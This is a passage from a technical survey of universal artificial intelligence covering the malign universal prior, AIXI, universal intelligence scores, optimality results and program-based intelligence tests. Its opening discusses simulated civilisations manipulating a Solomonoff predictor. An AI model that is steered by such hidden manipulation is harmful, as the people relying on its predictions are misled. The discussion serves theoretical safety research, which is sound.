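Christiano replies that no output rule this simple would read a camera either, because a program that reads a camera needs many states beyond those that simulate physics. The right comparison is therefore between rules that happen to read one camera and rules that read something a civilisation can control. A civilisation can also control what many rules read at once, for example by arranging star-sized clumps of matter, causing the most energetic events in its universe, or building a quadrillion cameras. Christiano challenges Cohen to describe a rule for reading a camera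 such that Christiano cannot find a simpler rule that reads data the civilisation controls.

This reply weakens Cohen's calculation, because the honest program's length must also include its output rule. But neither side calculated the length of an actual program, and a difference of 100 bits either way, which a different reference machine can easily produce, would change the conclusion. On a machine that gave the honest source a one-bit code, the malign programs would never dominate, though nobody could choose that machine without already knowing the source.

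The simulated beings must also understand the predictor well enough to manipulate it, although their whole universe is just one of the programs it considers. nostalgebraist doubted that they could do this with less computation than the predictor uses. A reply to *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency. A malign program would need a more efficient algorithm than the predictor that contains it, which is possible.

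A penalty for running time could reduce the threat from malign programs. In the variant of the speed prior by Filan and his co-authors, a program that runs for 2^300 steps loses 300 bits of weight, and simulating a universe until intelligent life appears may take a vast number of steps. A benign program that simulated all of physics would receive a similar penalty, but benign programs can use shortcuts, such as modelling only the statistics of camera images. Nobody has proved that malign programs lack comparable shortcuts.

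In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth partly withdraws another objection he had to the argument. He had thought that if an ideal predictor takes seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation whose owners will interfere, then perhaps people should too, and the prediction isn't really an attack. A comment under the post suggests that the problem may belong more to decision theory than to the theory of belief, because someone who expects manipulation can still refuse to do what the manipulators want. But refusing requires a policy for acting on predictions, and the Solomonoff predictor provides only probabilities.

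## Scoring agents that act: universal intelligence and its limits

Solomonoff's weights can apply to tasks as well as to sources. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) used them to define a score for any agent, including programs, animals and people. They began with the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then made each part precise. The mathematics closely resembles that of the Solomonoff predictor, but the predictor's most useful guarantees fail once the agent's actions affect its environment.

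### Rewards and value

In each cycle of interaction, an agent chooses an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards. An environment gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history and action, so it is a source whose output also depends on the agent's actions.

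In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a reward of 1 for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads with probability 0.8, guessing two is right 64% of the time and guessing one only 32%, so a good agent will notice the bias and change its guess. The agent doesn't need the game explained because it can learn the goal from the rewards, as a dog in training does from treats.

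To compare policies, we need a single number for each stream of rewards. Suppose one agent soon finds a way to get 0.9 in every cycle, while another averages 0.2 during 80 cycles of exploration and then gets 1.0 in every cycle. The second agent's total overtakes the first's only after 640 cycles. We usually discount a reward k cycles ahead by multiplying it by γ^k, where γ is less than 1, and scale the sum so that its maximum is 1. With γ = 0.95, the first agent's value is about 0.9 and the second's is about 0.21.

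An agent with this discount factor plans only about 20 cycles ahead. Because any fixed horizon is too short for some tasks, Legg and Hutter admitted only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, which makes discounting unnecessary. Most later papers went back to discounting. In both versions, the value of a policy in an environment is its expected total reward, which lies between 0 and 1.

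### The universal intelligence score

Legg and Hutter's score for a policy π is

Υ(π) = sum over all computable environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where V(π, μ) is the value of the policy in environment μ and K(μ) is the complexity of μ. The environments may be random, as long as a program can calculate their probabilities. The score itself is not computable, because K is not, although *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes a way to estimate it.

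Three environments show how the score works. In each, the agent can go left or right, and the full reward in cycle k is 2^(−k), so the total never exceeds 1. The first environment gives the full reward for going right and nothing for going left, and the second does the opposite. The third, which Legg and Hutter also use, gives the full reward whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one, and nothing in the first cycle.

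One agent always goes left. The other is a simple learner that starts by going right, repeats any action that has just earned a reward, and otherwise switches. Reference machine A has programs of 1, 3 and 2 bits for the three environments, respectively. Machine B swaps the codes for the first two.

| | Value of always left | Value of the learner | Weight on machine A | Weight on machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
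| Right pays | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Left pays | 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Alternation pays | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Score on machine A | 0.125 | 0.646 | | |
| Score on machine B | 0.500 | 0.458 | | |

In the third environment the learner repeats each successful action and then fails, so it earns a reward only every second cycle, for a total of 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3. On machine A the learner scores about five times as high as the agent that always goes left. On machine B the agent that always goes left scores higher, even though it ignores everything it observes and both agents behave exactly as before.

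Legg and Hutter compared the universal intelligence of several agents. An agent that acts at random scores low because it exploits no regularities. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is just one fairly complex environment. A program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after each observation scores higher than Deep Blue, and one whose table covers the last two cycles of interaction scores higher still. Legg and Hutter concede that it is usually hard to prove which of two more complex agents scores higher.

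*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that performance in environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits determines the score almost completely, although nearly all environments are more complex. This is probably too strong, because complex environments are so numerous that their small weights can add up to a noticeable share of the total, depending on the reference machine. But any single environment of more than 100 bits has a weight below 10^(−30), so skill in one such environment hardly affects the score.

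### AIXI

Expected rewards add up, so the score equals the policy's value in a single mixture environment ξ, which averages all the environments with the weights 2^(−K). This is the construction behind the Solomonoff predictor, with actions added. AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the policy with the highest value in this mixture and therefore the highest score. Writing a for actions, e for the observation and reward that follow each one, and r for the rewards, AIXI chooses the next action a₁ that maximises

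sum over e₁, max over a₂, sum over e₂, … of (r₁ + r₂ + …) · ξ(e₁e₂… given a₁a₂…)

The sums average over what the environment may do, and each "max" assumes that the agent will also choose its later actions optimally.

In the three-environment example on machine A, AIXI first goes right. If this earns a reward, AIXI keeps going right. If not, only the other two environments remain possible, and AIXI goes left because both reward it. In the third cycle it goes right again, because the environment that rewards alternation has twice the weight of the one that rewards going left, and the result shows which of the two AIXI is in. AIXI scores 0.672, the highest possible on machine A. On machine B the same policy scores only 0.438, less than the agent that always goes left.

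AIXI contains the Solomonoff predictor. Up to a constant factor, ξ is the probability that a universal machine outputs the observations and rewards when it reads the agent's actions along with fair coin flips. Without the actions, this is Solomonoff's M. When each action is a guess at the next bit, each correct guess earns a reward of 1, and the agent cares only about the next reward, AIXI predicts sequences well with any reference machine.

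*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses AIXI as the upper limit of intelligence, but only in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward across all environments, weighted as in the universal intelligence measure. Other agents can get more reward than AIXI in particular environments. AIXI is not computable, and the paper notes that brute-force approximations would need very rapid growth in computing power to raise the score linearly.

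The restriction to rewards is less essential, since *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to agents that maximise any continuous utility function of their history.

### When a mistake is permanent

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that no policy can be optimal in all environments at once. For example, suppose an agent starts in a corridor with two doors, each leading to a room with no exit. In one environment, the left room gives a reward of 1 in every cycle and the right room gives 0. In a second environment, the rewards are swapped. Nothing in the corridor reveals which environment the agent is in. An agent that chooses the left door has a value of almost 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, and choosing the right door reverses these values.

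A predictor that gives both environments equal weight and watches someone else open a door loses one bit on the first reward and nothing after that. An agent that opens the wrong door also learns at once which environment it is in, and it then correctly predicts a reward of 0 in every cycle. Its total prediction error stays within the convergence theorem's bound, but its regret in reward grows by 1 per cycle forever.

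A second difficulty arises even without traps. A predictor that guesses wrongly still sees the right bit, whereas an agent sees only the result of the action it took. Suppose the corridor now gives a reward of 1/2 per cycle and has one door to a room where the reward is either always 1 or always 0. This time the agent can come back. With γ = 0.95, trying the door is worthwhile only if the agent assigns a probability above 1/21, or about 4.8%, to the reward being 1. An agent that starts with a probability of 4% stays in the corridor, so it gets no evidence about the room and never revises that probability, even if the reward there is 1.

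AIXI can get stuck in this way. Its predictions about the results of its own policy converge to the truth, but its beliefs about actions it never takes may remain wrong. Hutter conjectured that AIXI would perform optimally on average in the long run in every computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter report in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) that Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. The result covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior, which is surprising because people usually assumed that such agents balance exploration against immediate reward in a principled way.

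Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can. This claim rests on a theorem that applies when some policy becomes optimal in every environment of a chosen class. The policy that is optimal for a mixture of the class then becomes optimal in all of them too. No policy becomes optimal in every computable environment, so the theorem does not apply to AIXI in its most general form.

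Legg and Hutter accepted that an intelligent agent may fall into some traps. In their example, someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Each "Yes" earns the player a note until the thirteenth round, when "Yes" gets the player shot. They argue that "Yes" was still the intelligent answer given the evidence, and that an agent should score well for making choices that are likely to succeed. This is a reasonable defence of AIXI against any single trap. But the prior determines which risks look reasonable, and the prior depends on the reference machine, so the defence holds only if that machine is well chosen.

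### Badly chosen reference machines

The invariance theorem implies that changing the reference machine adds at most a fixed number of bits, c, to a predictor's loss. For an agent, the same reasoning guarantees only that its score on machine U is at least 2^(−c) times its score on machine V. If c is 10, an agent that scores 0.9 on V may score as little as about 0.0009 on U.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, by Leike and Hutter, shows how serious this is. They take any computable policy, such as one that does nothing, and add to the mixture an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. The new mixture gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2.

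While the agent obeys, the special environment and ξ make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. If the agent disobeys, only ξ can still give any reward, and the expected value is at most ε/(1+ε), or about 0.0099 when ε = 0.01. AIXI therefore follows the policy as long as it expects a value of more than 0.01 from doing so, and never tests whether disobeying would end its rewards. Leike and Hutter call a prior with this effect a dogmatic prior.

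For ε = 0.01, an interpreter for an ordinary machine takes about 7 bits on the dogmatic machine that produces this prior. An interpreter for the dogmatic machine on the ordinary one is only a little longer than a description of the policy and the ordinary machine. Requiring the reference machine to be close to an ordinary one therefore does not exclude the dogmatic machine if the policy is simple. A Solomonoff predictor would lose at most about 7 bits from the same change, but AIXI may lose nearly all its reward.

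The damage extends to simple tasks. If an agent receives a reward of 1 for each correctly guessed bit, and the dogmatic policy guesses only every third bit correctly, AIXI averages 1/3 per cycle, while random guessing averages 1/2. An agent that maximizes only the next reward avoids this problem, because later punishment does not affect its choice.

Another universal machine makes AIXI indifferent. For an agent with two actions and a lifetime of m cycles, the machine reads the first m bits of each program as a mask and reverses the agent's action wherever the mask has a 1. All masks are equally likely, so each action is equally likely to reach the environment, whatever the agent does, and every policy has the same value. This machine is easier to reject as unnatural, since all its programs are longer than m bits, and the effect disappears if the agent lives for more than m cycles.

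Similar constructions can push scores close to the minimum or maximum. For example, a machine can give weight 1 − ε to an environment that gives reward 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one an ordinary AIXI would take, and reward 1 forever otherwise. On this machine, that AIXI scores at most ε, and every agent with a different first action scores at least 1 − ε. Conversely, an AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior scores close to the minimum on an ordinary machine. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a machine on which it scores within ε of the maximum.

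Even on a fixed machine, a high score does not prove that an agent learns. With γ = 0.95, the rewards after the first 90 cycles account for less than 1% of the value. A finite but impossibly large table could list what AIXI would do in every possible history of up to 90 cycles. A program that followed this table and then always took the same action would score within 0.01 of AIXI.

AIXI, like mixture predictors, is Pareto optimal, which means that no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Given a policy and any rival, they find the first situation in which the two act differently and build an environment that leads to it. An agent that acts as the policy does in that situation receives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and any other agent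 receives 0. The rival does worse in this environment, so it cannot do at least as well as the policy in all of them.

These environments also make rankings depend on the choice of reference machine. Whenever two agents act differently in a situation that both can reach, some reference machine gives nearly all the weight to an environment that favours the first agent and so ranks it higher, and another does the same for the second. Legg and Hutter's ranking of a simple learner above Deep Blue is plausible, but it too depends on a judgment about which machines are natural, and Müller's attempt to derive such a judgment from the theory failed.

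### Learning to act well eventually

One response is to seek guarantees that do not depend on the weights. Asymptotic optimality is based on the gap between the value of an agent's policy from its current position and the highest value any policy could achieve from there. Lattimore and Hutter call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap goes to zero in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over time goes to zero, which allows infinitely many bad mistakes as long as they become rare.

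For any computable discount function, no deterministic agent can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. In one environment, going up gives a reward of 1/2 and going down gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of downward moves there. A second environment is identical up to that point, but afterwards a long enough run of downward moves unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The agent never makes such a run, so it sees the same rewards in both environments and never discovers the larger reward. In the second environment, its value stays at least 1/4 below the best possible.

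No computable deterministic policy can be even weakly optimal. The proof adapts Putnam's argument, using an environment that gives a reward of 1 only for actions the policy does not choose. Under some discount functions, incomputable policies cannot be weakly optimal either. With weights of 1/(k(k+1)), for example, the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, and the long bursts of exploration it needs take up too much of its lifetime. For geometric discounting, however, Lattimore and Hutter constructed an incomputable agent that is weakly optimal in all deterministic computable environments.

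An agent can do better by choosing at random which environment to plan for. Thompson sampling, a method from the 1930s, draws one environment according to the current weights, follows the best policy for that environment until its horizon has passed, then draws again. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved that the expected gap in value goes to zero. The weight of the true environment never goes to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and learning what its best policy achieves. If the agent draws another environment that wrongly predicts a higher value, it tests that prediction by following that environment's best policy.

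Meeting the guarantee can mean losing a lot of reward. Leike and colleagues describe a machine with n + 1 levers. The first lever always gives a reward of 1 − ε, one of the others always gives 1, and the rest give 0. For small ε, always pulling the first lever maximizes expected discounted reward. With n = 100 and ε = 0.01, this policy loses 1 unit of reward over 100 cycles compared with always pulling the best lever. Thompson sampling tries about 50 levers before it finds the best one, so it loses about 50 units.

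Thompson sampling's regret also grows more slowly than time if mistakes are recoverable and the discount function behaves reasonably. Mistakes are recoverable if an agent that has followed even the worst policy so far can switch to the best one and regain nearly all of the value, with the loss going to zero over time. Mistakes in the corridor with two permanent doors are not recoverable, and no agent can keep its regret growing more slowly than time in both versions of it.

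An agent needs a more deliberate form of exploration to be strongly optimal. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduced Inq, which explores in bursts of various lengths and is more likely to start a burst the more it expects to learn from it. The total amount it can learn is finite, so its exploration gradually dies out. Inq is strongly optimal in all computable environments if its horizon is bounded. Inq is not computable, and according to the paper, no computable policy can be strongly optimal in all these environments.

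An agent can meet all these guarantees and still end in disaster, because they compare its expected reward only with the best it could still get from its current position. In the room where the reward is 0 forever, every action is equally good, so the agent counts as optimal. *AIXIjs* (2017) adds that in uncertain environments with traps, an agent can be asymptotically optimal only if it explores boldly enough to eventually fall into a trap.

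In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) assume that no course of action leads to near-maximal rewards forever. An untried course of action could then always be better, so a strongly optimal agent must keep trying everything. They prove that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent no longer gets recognisable opportunities to cause it with any fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or so restricted that it can't destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act before it became unable to destroy itself.

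### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI's definition also assumes that the agent is separate from its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare the agent to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons. A real program runs on hardware that its actions may damage, and it may interact with other programs that predict its behavior.

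The most direct remedy is to treat the agent's actions as part of the data and predict the whole history with Solomonoff's M. Wyeth and Hutter tested this idea on an environment in which the reward copies the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the probability M assigns to the next reward being a copy does not converge to 1. This is the problem of repeated bits among unpredictable ones, and as before, rescaling the probabilities solves it for deterministic environments. The bad sequences are adversarial, and an agent of this kind might never produce one, so how well the agent would do in practice remains an open question.

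AIXI's actions are harder to compute than any environment on its list, so a world with a second AIXI is not on the list and the grain-of-truth requirement fails. Reflective oracles remove this difficulty. A reflective oracle answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program consults the same oracle. It avoids paradox by answering at random in borderline cases. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists for any finite set of symbols. Programs can therefore approximate agents built on it, but there is no limit on how much computation this may require.

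A fixed reflective oracle also helps with pure prediction, because it makes each program's probabilities add up to one even if the program stops printing. Kusum (2026) uses this property in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* to study whether the resulting predictor can compete with a strategy that predicts only part of a stream.

Self-prediction is central to the theory that Meulemans and colleagues published in November 2025. Their agents assign probabilities to whole universes, including their own policies, so they predict their own actions as well as their observations. Such an agent's decision is then evidence about what similar agents will do.

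Suppose two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. If the agent treats the other player's choice as independent of its own, defecting is always better. If it believes with probability q that the other player will make the same choice, its expected score is 3q for cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) for defecting, so cooperating is better when q exceeds 5/7.

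Solomonoff's weights favour this belief because they favour universes with shorter descriptions. If a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, describing two copies of it takes those 1,000 bits plus a short instruction to reuse them, while describing two unrelated policies of that length takes about 2,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if their agents' beliefs have a grain of truth, the agents converge towards an equilibrium in which each one's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs. They also construct a universal predictor that meets this condition without a reflective oracle. The equilibrium is subjective because beliefs about actions that nobody tries can still be wrong. Further conditions are necessary before the agents' behaviour is optimal given their actual similarity.

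Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, show that an agent need not model its environment. Their agent, AIQI, predicts the total reward that will follow each available action, given its own future behaviour. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but acts at random at a small fixed rate. The total for an action is known only after many cycles, so AIQI rotates through several predictors, and each one's last total is complete before its next turn. If the predictors have a grain of truth, the gap between AIQI's value and the best possible value eventually stays below any chosen ε. The same proof technique works for Self-AIXI, an earlier agent that predicts its own behaviour, if it also occasionally acts at random. AIXI has no such guarantee for ε below 1/4.

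For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, Kim and Lee's theorem allows a random action at most once in 2,000 cycles, but these actions never stop. If one of two actions opens the door to a room where the reward is 0 forever, AIQI will open it by accident after about 4,000 cycles on average, even if it has correctly predicted what is behind the door. AIQI also learns less than AIXI from watching others. When another policy has produced the history, AIQI estimates how good each action is for that policy, and the best action for that policy may not be the best one for AIQI.

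### Claims about general agents

The theory supports calling an agent general if the claim specifies the environments and their weights. AIXI has the highest expected reward under the weights that define it, and this result does not require the environment to be stationary or simple. The theory does not establish a scale of intelligence that is independent of the reference machine, or show that a sufficiently intelligent agent would succeed in every environment. Good average performance can be guaranteed where agents can recover from their mistakes, which is plausible for a video game that restarts but much less so for driving a car or running a power station.

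Where mistakes are permanent, an agent needs outside help to have a useful performance guarantee. Cohen and his co-authors propose an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor choose its actions whenever it would otherwise explore, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of handing over control goes to zero. In the corridor with two doors, a mentor who knows which room gives reward can open the right one. Like regret for predictors, Mentee's guarantee compares it with an actual rival instead of the best conceivable policy, so the guarantee is weak if the mentor performs poorly.

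## Tests built from small programs

No program can compute Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence score, so researchers have built tests from a limited number of small programs, stopping any program that runs too long. Some tests measure prediction, while others measure action or the ability to write short programs. The subjects have included university staff, simple learning algorithms and language models.

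### From a definition to a test that runs

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, by Shane Legg and Joel Veness, describes a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. The test draws programs by coin flips, as in the definition of Solomonoff's M, and never computes the complexity of an environment. Short programs are drawn more often, so a plain average of an agent's rewards over the sampled programs gives simple environments more weight. If several programs generate the same environment, it counts each time one of them is drawn.

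The programs are written in BF, a minimal language with eight instructions that move a pointer along a tape, change the symbol under it, read, write and loop. Legg and Veness chose BF because it is easy to sample programs from, and they added an instruction that writes a random symbol so that environments can be unpredictable. In each cycle, the program can read the agent's past actions and then writes a reward, scaled to between −100 and 100, and an observation.

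| In the theory | In the AIQ |
|---|---|
| Any universal machine | BF with a few changes |
| All computable environments | A random sample, usually of 10,000 programs |
| Weights from the shortest program | The chance of drawing a program |
| Programs that may run forever | A limit of 1,000 steps per cycle |
| Total reward of at most 1 | Average reward over a fixed number of cycles |
| Expected reward | Reward from a single trial |

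Each replacement affects what the test measures. About 90% of programs stay within the time limit. The others include endless loops and environments that are merely slow. The test discards both because it has no way to distinguish them, so it covers only environments that are quick to compute. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) suggests a more principled way to account for time, which is to restate the universal intelligence score with the speed prior. The AIQ also leaves out programs that have no read instruction or no write instruction, since these don't use the agent's actions or don't produce rewards.

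One random bit decides whether to reverse the sign of all rewards, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average. Legg and Veness ran each program with both settings, which reduces the noise in the estimate. They also sorted programs into groups, sampled more heavily from groups with widely varying scores, and corrected the average for the uneven sampling. This made the test about four times as efficient, which matters because accuracy improves slowly with sample size. If scores vary between programs with a standard deviation of 50, a simple sample of 10,000 programs gives a standard error of 0.5, and halving that error takes 40,000 programs.

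Legg and Veness tested an agent that acts at random, one that tracks the average reward of each action but ignores its observations, and three versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward will follow each action in each situation. They also tested MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI that predicts with context tree weighting and plans by simulating many possible futures. With 100,000 cycles per environment, the agents ranked as expected, from the random agent at the bottom to MC-AIXI at the top. In shorter runs, all the learning agents scored lower and MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations consistently raised its score. Raising its context depth above 8, which let it look further back, made no clear difference.

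The agents ranked as expected, which is reassuring but weak evidence, since many ordinary benchmarks would probably rank them the same way. The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem, because a badly chosen one can reverse a ranking. The overall pattern held when Legg and Veness changed the number of tape symbols from 5 to 2, 10 or 20, and when they swapped the order of rewards and observations, but these are all small changes to one machine. They call their result a single data point in favour of the view that simple, natural machines give sensible rankings, though they are somewhat encouraged that BF was the first machine they tried.

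### Letter series and complete enumerations

A test of pure prediction can be much simpler. José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado proposed the C-test in 1998, and Hernández-Orallo gave it to people. The subject sees a series of letters and has to continue it. After b, e, h, k, for example, the answer is n. The alphabet starts again after z. Programs for a small machine with three registers generate the series.

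Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) explain in *Comparing humans and AI agents* that a subject's result on the C-test is the sum of its performances on series of increasing complexity. The test measures complexity with a variant by Levin, which adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 10-bit program that runs for 64 steps counts as 10 + 6 = 16 bits, while a 14-bit program that takes 2 steps counts as 15. The time penalty makes this quantity computable, because a search can discard any program that has run too long to be the best. But according to Legg and Veness, finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program for the C-test meant running over 2 trillion programs. The AIQ avoids this search, but it leaves the complexity of each environment unknown and provides only the length of one program that generates it.

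The C-test includes only series that have a unique explanation, and a shorter part of the series must already support that explanation. These rules make the correct continuation hard to dispute, but they also select the problems on which people and programs are most likely to agree.

The C-test closely resembles a section of an IQ test and has a similar weakness. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) describe a program that took IQ tests by handling a few question formats, such as inserting a missing letter or number. In *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues explain that such tests evaluate narrow abilities and assume that these reflect a person's broader abilities. This assumption may fail for anything that isn't human. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues infer that simple programs could do well on C-tests too. Legg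 and Veness add that a series of letters cannot test exploration, because the subject's answers don't affect what comes next.

Franz (2015), in *Toward Tractable Universal Induction Through Recursive Program Learning*, objects to the C-test's selection of series. A learner that is general at a low level of complexity should handle every sequence up to that level, so a measure of progress cannot leave out large groups of them. Franz therefore ran every Turing machine with two or three states. His design allows (15n)^(2n) instruction tables for n states, which gives 810,000 machines with two states and about 8.3 billion with three. He stopped each machine after 50 output symbols or 400 steps. The two-state machines produced only 210 different sequences and the three-state machines only 43,295, because many machines print the same thing.

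The task is to find a short description of each sequence. A description succeeds if its length does not grow with the sequence, apart from the bits needed to specify where to stop. Ordinary zip compression fails by this standard. Franz's program uses four building blocks: a constant run, an alternation, a sequence with equal steps, and a single number. It applies them repeatedly to its own results. For example, the numbers 3, 3, 3, 9, 9, 9, 9, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 take 87 bits in his coding. The program rewrites them as the values 3, 9, 6 and the run lengths 3, 4, 5, which together take 36 bits. The run lengths are themselves a sequence with equal steps, so describing them as "start at 3, add 1, three terms" shortens their part from 15 bits to 10.

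This program compressed all the sequences from two-state machines and about 80% of a random sample of 200 from three-state machines. The descriptions averaged 22 bits for two-state machines, whose instruction tables take about 20 bits, and 27 bits for three-state machines, whose tables take about 33. A description can be shorter than the table because a machine may never use some of its instructions.

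Franz accepts that a narrow algorithm might also solve all the simple problems, and that his own program is narrow in several ways. His benchmark counts each distinct sequence once, however many machines print it, so it does not use Solomonoff's weights. Complete coverage also quickly becomes impractical, since adding a fourth state would multiply the number of machines by about 20,000.

### People and a simple learner on the same test

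In *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed an "anytime" test, which an examiner can stop at any moment and still get a score. They wanted it to suit any human, animal or artificial subject, whatever its speed or level of ability. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues built a simplified version that did not adjust for speed and gave it to 20 people and the Q-learning algorithm.

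Each environment is a small network of cells. Two figures, Good and Evil, move through it by repeating a fixed list of actions. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits, and Evil leaves negative ones. The subject moves around the same cells and sees everything, but has to work out which figure is which. The underlying theory requires that random moves earn zero on average and that the subject never gets stuck where all rewards are good or all are bad. The second requirement excludes traps, such as a corridor with two permanent doors, where general agents have the weakest guarantees.

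The people were doctoral students and staff from a university department. Each test had seven environments, each with three to nine cells, and 350 moves in total. At about four seconds per move, a test took roughly 20 minutes. On a scale from −1 to 1, the people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259. The difference was not statistically significant, and with only 20 tests for each, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of 0.05.

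The design favoured Q-learning in several ways. The experimenters had tried 400 combinations of settings for it on similar environments and kept the best. Q-learning also started afresh in each environment, whereas people could not forget the previous one. Legg and Veness suspect that the random structure of the environments suits algorithms better than people.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was probably not general enough, because they do not consider Q-learning very intelligent. This argument is partly circular, since a test that counts as valid only when it confirms our beliefs about its subjects cannot correct those beliefs. The test's simplifications are a better reason for the same conclusion. Good and Evil never react to the subject, and the experimenters did not use a general programming language to generate their movements. The test measured how quickly a subject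 can exploit a short repeating pattern, and a simple algorithm may be as good at this as a person.

### Asking language models for short programs

Language models can write programs, so researchers can ask them directly for a short description of data. In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave models a sequence of bytes and asked for the shortest Python program that prints it. An automatic check runs the program for up to five seconds and compares its output with the original sequence. A wrong program counts as no compression.

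In one of their examples, a program compresses a sequence better than either gzip or a language model does. The sequence is 74 bytes, or 592 bits, long and has some irregular numbers before and after runs such as 110, 113, 116. Gzip shortens files by using repeated strings and common symbols, which don't help here, so its output is longer than the original. Arithmetic coding with a language model's predictions reduces the sequence to 416 bits. A program that lists the irregular numbers and describes the runs takes 320 bits in a small language that the researchers designed for such sequences.

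The test used 128-byte pieces of real audio, text and human DNA, along with synthetic sequences from random programs in the small language. The relative length in the table is the size of GPT-4o's correct programs, compressed with gzip, divided by the size of the gzipped data. A value above 1 means that the program was longer.

| Data | Llama-3.1-405B, correct | GPT-4o, correct | GPT-4o, relative length |
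|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit audio | 35.6% | 69.5% | 1.34 |
| 8-bit audio | 15.0% | 36.4% | 1.43 |
| Audio features | 29.6% | 83.8% | 1.33 |
| DNA | 24.8% | 50.3% | 1.73 |
| Text | 6.5% | 54.2% | 1.94 |
| Synthetic | 33.3% | 44.7% | 1.65 |

These models date from 2024, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model trained to reason before answering, did about as well as GPT-4o.

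When Yoran and colleagues examined a sample of correct programs, more than 95% of those for real data repeated the data in some form, compared with 20% for synthetic data. Accuracy on real data therefore mostly measured how carefully the models copied it. The relative program lengths partly reflect the measuring method, because gzip is poorly suited to short Python programs. Nobody knows the shortest program for a given piece of audio or DNA, so when a model fails to find a short one, the model may be at fault or the data may not have one.

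The design has advantages, though. A program either prints the data or it doesn't, so there are no false successes. New data are plentiful, and longer sequences make the test harder. Because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, nobody can be sure that further compression is impossible.

Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues tested newer models in *SuperARC*. The paper first appeared in 2025, and *Nature Communications* published a later version in 2026. The name refers to ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles. In the main test, a model receives 100 short binary sequences and has to give a formula for each one that reproduces it. An answer that just prints the sequence earns at most 1/100 of a point, and one that lists the positions of the 1s earns at most 1/10. Any other correct answer can earn up to 1 point, depending on how simple it is compared with the sequence. The final score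 is the average.

| Model | Other correct answers | Lists of positions | Copies | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude-3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| ChatGPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Claude-4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
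| Gemini-3-Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues interpret the zeros as a decline in the newer models' algorithmic reasoning. King's College London announced in *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* that leading language models "are still far from AGI or ASI" (artificial general intelligence or artificial superintelligence).

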